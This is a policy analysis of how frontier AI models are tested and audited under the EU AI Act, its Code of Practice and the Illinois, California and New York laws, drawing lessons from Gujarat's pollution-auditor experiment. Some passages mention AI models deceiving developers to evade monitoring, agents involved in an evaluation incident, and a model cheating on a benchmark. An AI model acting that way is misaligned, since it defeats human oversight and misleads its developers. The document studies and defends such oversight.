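The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), and the European Commission can add others. The three US states set their threshold at 10^26, ten times as high.

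Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not specify who must do the testing, so a developer can comply by testing its own model.

The Commission can check the developer's work by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including access to source code.

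If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of the state laws gives officials a comparable right. But the Commission does not have to test every model, and developers do not have to wait for its approval before releasing one. Article 92 also does not mention activations or fine-tuning, so evaluators who needed them would have to argue that they count as "other" technical means.

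The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly meant to delay separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. It did not include a change to the August 2026 date.

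### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it meets Article 55. Developers that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show their compliance in another way.

Signatories agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. To qualify, an outside evaluator must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The signatory must give the evaluator adequate access, information and time. The Code's appendix on evaluation teams mentions activations, gradients and logits as forms of access that may be appropriate, and treats 20 business days as an indication of adequate time, not a fixed minimum. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the evaluator's prompts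 and the model's replies without permission, which helps keep test questions from leaking but relies on signatories keeping their promise.

The access a signatory must give depends largely on what "appropriate" means. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code accepts best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Two signatories could therefore both claim to have followed the Code even if one offered an API and the other offered gradients.

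A signatory can do without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when, for the risk in question, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has been through a full assessment or meets the Code's other conditions for a safe reference. The developer makes that comparison itself, partly with quick benchmarks. This is reasonable for a small update, but closely related models can differ in ways that such benchmarks would miss, as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 did.

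The second exception applies when the developer has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but has failed to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, this could happen fairly often, and stricter security requirements would make it more likely. The developer must justify using either exception in the model report it sends to the Commission's AI Office.

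The Code's signatories also agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access after release to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, a commitment much like the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

### Illinois SB 315

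The Illinois Senate passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

The main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction,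 by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, decides on release, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess those risks. The act does not set the thresholds or prescribe the tests.

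A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents and may require the work to take place on its premises. Carly Tryens of AVERI, which endorsed the bill, complained that laws of this kind require security during audits but offer little guidance on how to achieve it, according to MINT Research. The act does not mention queries, weights or any other form of access to the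 model.

An auditor could still argue for some access. The audit covers every requirement in the act's section on frameworks, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publishes a claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor may need to test the model to check the claim. However, the ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the auditor might review only the evidence the developer had at the time.

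The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures, assess the company's internal controls, and list the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may make redactions to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The act lets the developer redact the report on the same grounds even when officials ask to see it.

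The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to arrange the audit or to follow the framework. A poor audit report could therefore lead to a penalty, but the act does not allow the state to stop a release because of the report.

The act has two weaknesses as a check on dangerous models. A developer can make its framework easier to comply with by promising less, although the public can read and criticise the framework. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage, AVERI's director, has suggested that audited companies could pay for audits without selecting the auditor, or could contribute to a common fund.

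### California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Illinois's law builds on California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which will apply from 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the audit requirement as the Illinois law's most significant departure from both.

Governor Hochul approved New York's original bill in December 2025 but considered it too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the law with California's SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department may therefore be able to tighten some requirements without a new law.

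Both states require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and discloses the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently meet the disclosure requirement by stating that no outsider had tested the model.

The most unusual duty requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the New York summaries from public records requests. Officials will therefore learn about some risks months before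 a model is released, or from models that are never released. But the developer writes the summary, and officials have no stated right to examine the model behind it.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident might have met that condition, but this is arguable because the agents were taking part in an evaluation at the time.

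All of these laws allow outside testing but do not require it. In New York and Illinois, for example, giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can invite testers without first publishing a release report.

Two bills in the New York State Senate would go further. Senator Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) in May to set minimum standards for frameworks, which would make it harder to comply by promising little. The other bill would add third-party verifiers to the RAISE Act. Virginia's law on verification organisations imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's SB 813 also imposes none.

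| | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois |
| Outside check | Evaluation by outsiders under the Code, with exceptions; Commission may also test | Yearly compliance audit | None required | None required |
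| Access owed | "Appropriate" access for evaluators; API, source code and other means for the Commission | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None to the model | None to the model |
| Main recipients | AI Office | Public, emergency agency and attorney general, with redactions | Public; emergency office | Public; Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
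| Applies from | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### One developer under all four laws

Larkspur is a hypothetical California company with $4 billion in yearly revenue and customers in Illinois, New York and the EU. It has signed the Code of Practice. Its engineers start using a new model internally in January 2028, and the company releases the model in June. The model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so it falls under all four laws.

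Larkspur's first disclosures concern internal use of the model. If Larkspur assesses the risk that the model could evade the company's controls during internal use, it must send a summary of the assessment to each of the three states, normally on its quarterly schedule, but no state official gets access to the model.

In the spring, the Code requires Larkspur to give outside evaluators access to its model. For a large jump in capability, Larkspur might let them fine-tune the model and see its output probabilities, and give them 20 business days for testing. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with Larkspur's own assessment. If Larkspur concludes that the model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, it can skip the outside evaluation and send the AI Office its reasons instead.

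Larkspur publishes a report for the three states when it releases the model in June. One document will probably satisfy all three, since New York and Illinois both accept a model card, the technical summary that developers usually publish anyway. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

The auditor hired under the Illinois law arrives later that year. It can read Larkspur's unredacted framework, test records and release approvals, perhaps in a room at the company's offices. If it finds that Larkspur skipped a promised test, Illinois could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.025% of the company's yearly revenue. The European Commission could fine Larkspur up to $120 million for breaking the AI Act.

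The Commission might never examine the model. But if the scientific panel warned the Commission of a danger, the Commission's experts could demand API access and the source code, and Larkspur could not lawfully refuse a valid request.

If Larkspur's revenue were $300 million, it would be exempt from the audit, the frameworks and the internal-use summaries in all three states, but not from the EU's duties, which have no revenue threshold. If it had not signed the Code, it would have made no general commitment to outside evaluation. If it kept the model for internal use only, the states would still expect their summaries, but the AI Act would probably have much less effect, because its duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market.

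### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, the administration directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI rules from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws.

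EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. No statute had cancelled them by 29 November, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois still stood. But a state may change its law before a court decides. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker version, which EPIC said removed many important safety and testing requirements.

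Congress could override state laws more securely. Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require independent audits nationwide but bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It is unclear from that phrase alone what would happen to the Illinois audit, which is already law but does not begin until 2028.

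The bill would also let the federal government issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. This procedure would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Anthropic had no such procedure when the government suspended access to its models in June.

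Trahan's newer outline, from 19 November, calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one but would override weaker state laws. Illinois could probably keep its yearly audit if the federal version were less frequent or less thorough. If Illinois's audits were more frequent but the federal law gave auditors access to the model, it would be harder to decide which law was more protective. In January, the question goes to a House with a Democratic majority.

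## What institutional oversight adds to voluntary testing

Voluntary testing has achieved a good deal. UK AISI's findings led OpenAI to repair its filters, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and Google let outsiders test a private model with questions that Google did not see. But the developers could have refused these tests. A law or public body could take the choice of tester away from the developer, guarantee access, set common tests, protect people who report problems and attach consequences to a bad result. A regime can have some of these powers without the others. Illinois, for example, will require audits but let each developer pick its auditor.

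### Choosing the tester

Developers have often chosen capable and fairly critical evaluators. Apollo Research, for example, was willing to publicly dispute the scope of its work with OpenAI. But a developer that chooses its testers may also be able to choose which results people see.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 0.4 chance of passing a test, and its developer hires three independent testers but publishes only the most favorable result. The published result is a fail only if the model fails all three tests, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 0.22. The model therefore passes publicly with a probability of about 0.78, even if every tester does honest work.

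The earlier example makes the effect on readers clearer. In it, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and each test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| What the public sees | Dangerous models that look clean | Safe models that look clean | Share of clean-looking models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 4.5% |
| The cleanest of three tests | 78 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 8.0% |
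| Three tests, all clean | 6 of 100 | 772 of 900 | 0.8% |

Three tests are strong evidence if readers see all the results, but weaker evidence than a single test if the developer publishes only the best one. Requiring three clean results would exclude about 14% of safe models, because they would fail at least one test. If the testers use similar methods, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the differences between the rows will be smaller.

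Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer was doing this, because developers sometimes do not name the evaluators they used, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. A developer would similarly inflate its performance ranking by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants of its models before releasing Llama 4, according to leaderboard research that MINT Research checked.

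A public body could prevent selective publication by making developers register every outside test before it starts and disclose the result. Registration would not help if the developer hired one lenient tester to begin with, so someone other than the developer also has to choose the tester. There is good evidence from another industry about the effects of choosing testers this way.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

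From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the usual cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

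Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
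- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, often just below it. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but standard audits reported only 7% as over it.

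The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Average pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It rarely used its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

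The regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how software now assigns auditors at random across the state and plants pay a fixed price.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. Accuracy pay probably helped on its own, because reported pollution jumped at the new plants when that pay began, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

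Repeat measurements would be the easiest part of Gujarat's pollution audits to apply to AI testing. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests on the same model checkpoint. This would expose careless or dishonest work, but not a badly designed test that both evaluators used. Gujarat had agreed limits for each pollutant and standard ways to measure it, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about what some of their scores mean.

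Random assignment would be harder with AI evaluators because they are few and specialised. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they could do much the same work. A lottery among AI evaluators might send experts on deception to test a model on pathogens. A public body could instead draw lots within each speciality, if there were enough evaluators to make a lottery worthwhile.

The source of the pressure also differs. Gujarat's auditors needed fees, while many AI evaluators take no fee but need access to the next model. A central fund would do little about this need for access, and it would not make reluctant companies take part. In each year of the experiment, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report, and the new system did not clearly change this. Some of those plants had closed or were not liable for an audit, but others chose to risk a penalty.

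### Who pays the evaluator

Critics of outside testing often say that evaluators depend on the companies they test. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, largely supports this criticism. It says evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk.

AVERI, the institute behind the paper, refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, which removes the incentive to please a paying client. But it accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and a developer could still withdraw the credits or decline to take part in another test.

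Donations may not be enough to pay for regular audits of the whole industry. Financial auditors commonly limit the share of a firm's fees that comes from one client to 10% or 15%. An evaluator whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, which is above either limit. It would need other customers or a looser rule.

Brundage's suggestion that "auditees can pay but not select" would deal with this more directly, because the company could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. Gujarat's present system works this way. Whoever assigned the auditors would need protection from lobbying, which a lottery would help provide.

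Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer that must cover the losses from an accident wants an accurate estimate of the risk, even if the estimate is bad news for the developer. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to audit a risk it does not cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds too little evidence to recommend any of these arrangements and calls for research.

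### A right to access

Voluntary access deepened quickly in 2026. In January, outside evaluators mostly had API access, and by the end of the year OpenAI had agreed to let several of them examine its training and internal tests. But developers can still set the terms, and UK AISI temporarily lost early access to new models because the US government asked the companies to wait.

Auditors in other fields have firmer rights to information than AI testers who rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields including finance, health and environmental protection. Every system they compared gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, such as a right to enter a building or read accounts.

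The usefulness of such a right in AI would depend on what it includes. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The higher AALs cover the whole company, while access levels AL1 to AL3 concern a single model.

| Level | Time and access | What it should detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; API access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
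| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the areas sampled; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
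| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; separate audit teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, as the colleges did with readings in Gujarat. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable. It offered a guess that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

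Voluntary testing is least likely to be enough at the top two levels, which are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Such a company would probably not volunteer, and if it did, it could end the audit when the auditors got close to finding the deception. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors, which would seem to rule out even the "pay but not select" arrangement unless the company's money first went into a common fund.

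Auditors can put some pressure on companies without a legal right to access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. This pressure works only if the auditor is free to publish the conclusion and customers or officials care about it.

### The same tests for every firm

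Developers have made some progress towards common testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, and evaluators have agreed on the AEF-1 standard, but participation is uneven. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. It reported no known outside testing of Chinese models before release.

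*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) points out that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released. If one company releases a dangerous model without a proper test, others may treat that as a reason to relax their own limits. A company that tests carefully also bears a cost that less careful rivals avoid.

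A regulator could require every developer to run the same tests with the same time and tools, and publish the results in a comparable form. Voluntary evaluators may avoid such comparisons to stay on good terms with the companies, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report.

A common test may miss the same problem in every model. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition software from many companies, but for years it did not measure whether accuracy varied between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit Gender Shades, an audit by outside researchers, with exposing the gap. When NIST did measure this, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. A regulator would therefore do well to set a common core of tests and leave evaluators some time for tests of their own choosing. That would also make it harder for developers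 to prepare a model for the test.

### Protected reporting and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees may know things that an outside evaluator would not think to ask about, such as that a safety test was rushed or that nobody reads the alerts. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not shared with senior managers, but also warn that employees may censor themselves. A company can promise not to punish staff for talking to evaluators, but it usually decides what the promise covers.

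OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why this is difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's claim that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed a "breach of trust", but did not describe the breach. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

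The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

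These accounts omit what Korbak told METR and which rule OpenAI thinks he broke, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The dispute is partly about who controls communication with evaluators. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided on the penalty. If Korbak's account is accurate, he was talking to an evaluator that was examining one of OpenAI's failures. Other employees might reasonably conclude that telling evaluators as little as possible is safer, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

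A law could let employees discuss the subject of an audit with an approved auditor who must keep the information confidential. It should not let them send evaluators whatever they like, because companies need to protect their secrets. If the company alleged a breach, an outside body could examine the allegation before or after any dismissal. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers and, at its highest level, rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

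Evaluators may need protection too, because an auditor might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a critical report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a limited legal safe harbour for auditors who follow accepted practice, but warns against one so broad that nobody is liable if a model causes harm.

### Consequences when a model fails

Developers already fix many of the faults that evaluators report, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview on its own judgement. But a voluntary evaluator that finds something serious usually cannot make the developer delay release.

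A developer can try to hold itself to its own safety framework through a third-party compliance review, a voluntary check on whether it follows the framework. By May 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised such reviews. Homewood and colleagues describe several versions. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place and does not delay any actions. In the comprehensive version, accountants work with technical experts every 12 months, examine internal systems and interview staff. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

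Even a minimalist review might help, since there is evidence that employees work better when they expect an audit. But like the Illinois audits, it would not examine whether the framework is strict enough, a question Homewood and colleagues leave to a separate "adequacy" review. The company could also abandon the arrangement, including the promise to delay, because no law requires it.

Legal penalties are harder to escape, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that companies respond to the penalties they expect to face. Fining developers for missing paperwork will probably improve their paperwork, but a penalty can change what they release only if it depends on how dangerous the model is or how well they control it.

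Penalties also make independent testers more important, because a developer that could lose a product launch has more reason to look for a lenient tester. Before the audit experiment in Gujarat, the state could already close a plant over a bad audit report, but the threat achieved little because auditors wrote so many false reports.

### Objections to compulsory testing

Many tests are too immature to decide whether a company may sell a product. If a law had banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours, for example, whether GPT-5.6 Sol was banned would have depended on METR's rule for counting cheating. This is a good reason to avoid fixed pass marks, but a law could still require companies to allow tests and disclose the results. It could also first address dangers that testers have demonstrated, since danger is easier to establish than safety. US drug law developed in stages. Congress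 required approval before sale after a 1937 disaster, and proof that a drug works after the thalidomide tragedy.

A clean official result could also reassure people too much. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to a civil liberties group, but accuracy was a separate issue from how it had collected people's photographs, which was the subject of its legal troubles. Stating an assurance level and an expiry date should reduce such misunderstandings, but many people still think a financial audit rules out fraud, even though auditors have published careful reports for decades.

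Some critics argue that testing misplaces the burden of proof, which should fall on developers to show that their models are safe. They also say that evaluators lend companies credibility and draw money away from campaigns for binding rules. Evaluators can reply that binding rules are useless without people who know how to test a model. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, depends on a supply of qualified outside testers. But the critics are right that developers don't bear the burden now, because neither the EU nor the state laws make them wait for a passing result before every release.

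*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people outside the developers worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If every company suddenly needed an audit, auditors might rush and do poor work. Accounting firms could manage audits and hire specialists for the technical work, and academics could train as part-time auditors. Both would take time, which is a reason to announce an audit requirement well before it applies.

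Compulsory tests could also delay useful products, including safety fixes if every update had to wait four weeks. A law could exempt small updates and let evaluators start work during training. It would then need to define "small" clearly enough that developers could not use the exemption for larger updates. Some delay is probably worth accepting for major releases, given that evaluators now often get a week or less.

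Regulators and auditors can come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a standard warning about auditors who rely on a few large clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that the United States created after Enron's collapse. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because most developers and auditors would prefer friendly inspectors, the paper recommends that many of the body's board members come from outside both industries. This would make capture harder but would not rule it out.

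A government that can stop a release can also favour one company or punish another. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made this worry more concrete. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors do most of the work while governments set and enforce the rules, so that no single institution controls everything. Published criteria and a right of appeal would also help. Governments also face practical limits. They struggle to hire specialists, and Raji and colleagues found that the US Food and Drug Administration largely relied on manufacturers' own figures when it assessed medical devices that use AI.

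### The case that developers know best

Apollo Research thinks outside testers are most useful for the faults that a developer has least reason to examine. It accepts that developers, who know their own models best and can fix a fault the same day, have the advantage in ordinary debugging.

Expertise also does not stop a company's incentives from skewing its safety decisions. Boeing's engineers knew the 737 MAX better than any inspector, and regulators let the company do much of the certification itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* attributes the aircraft's two fatal crashes partly to this arrangement, under which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

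Developers can therefore do most of the testing without being the final judges of the results. The colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, but auditors did not know which ones would be repeated. An AI regulator could let developers run their own tests and send an independent evaluator to repeat a few of them, without telling developers in advance which ones.
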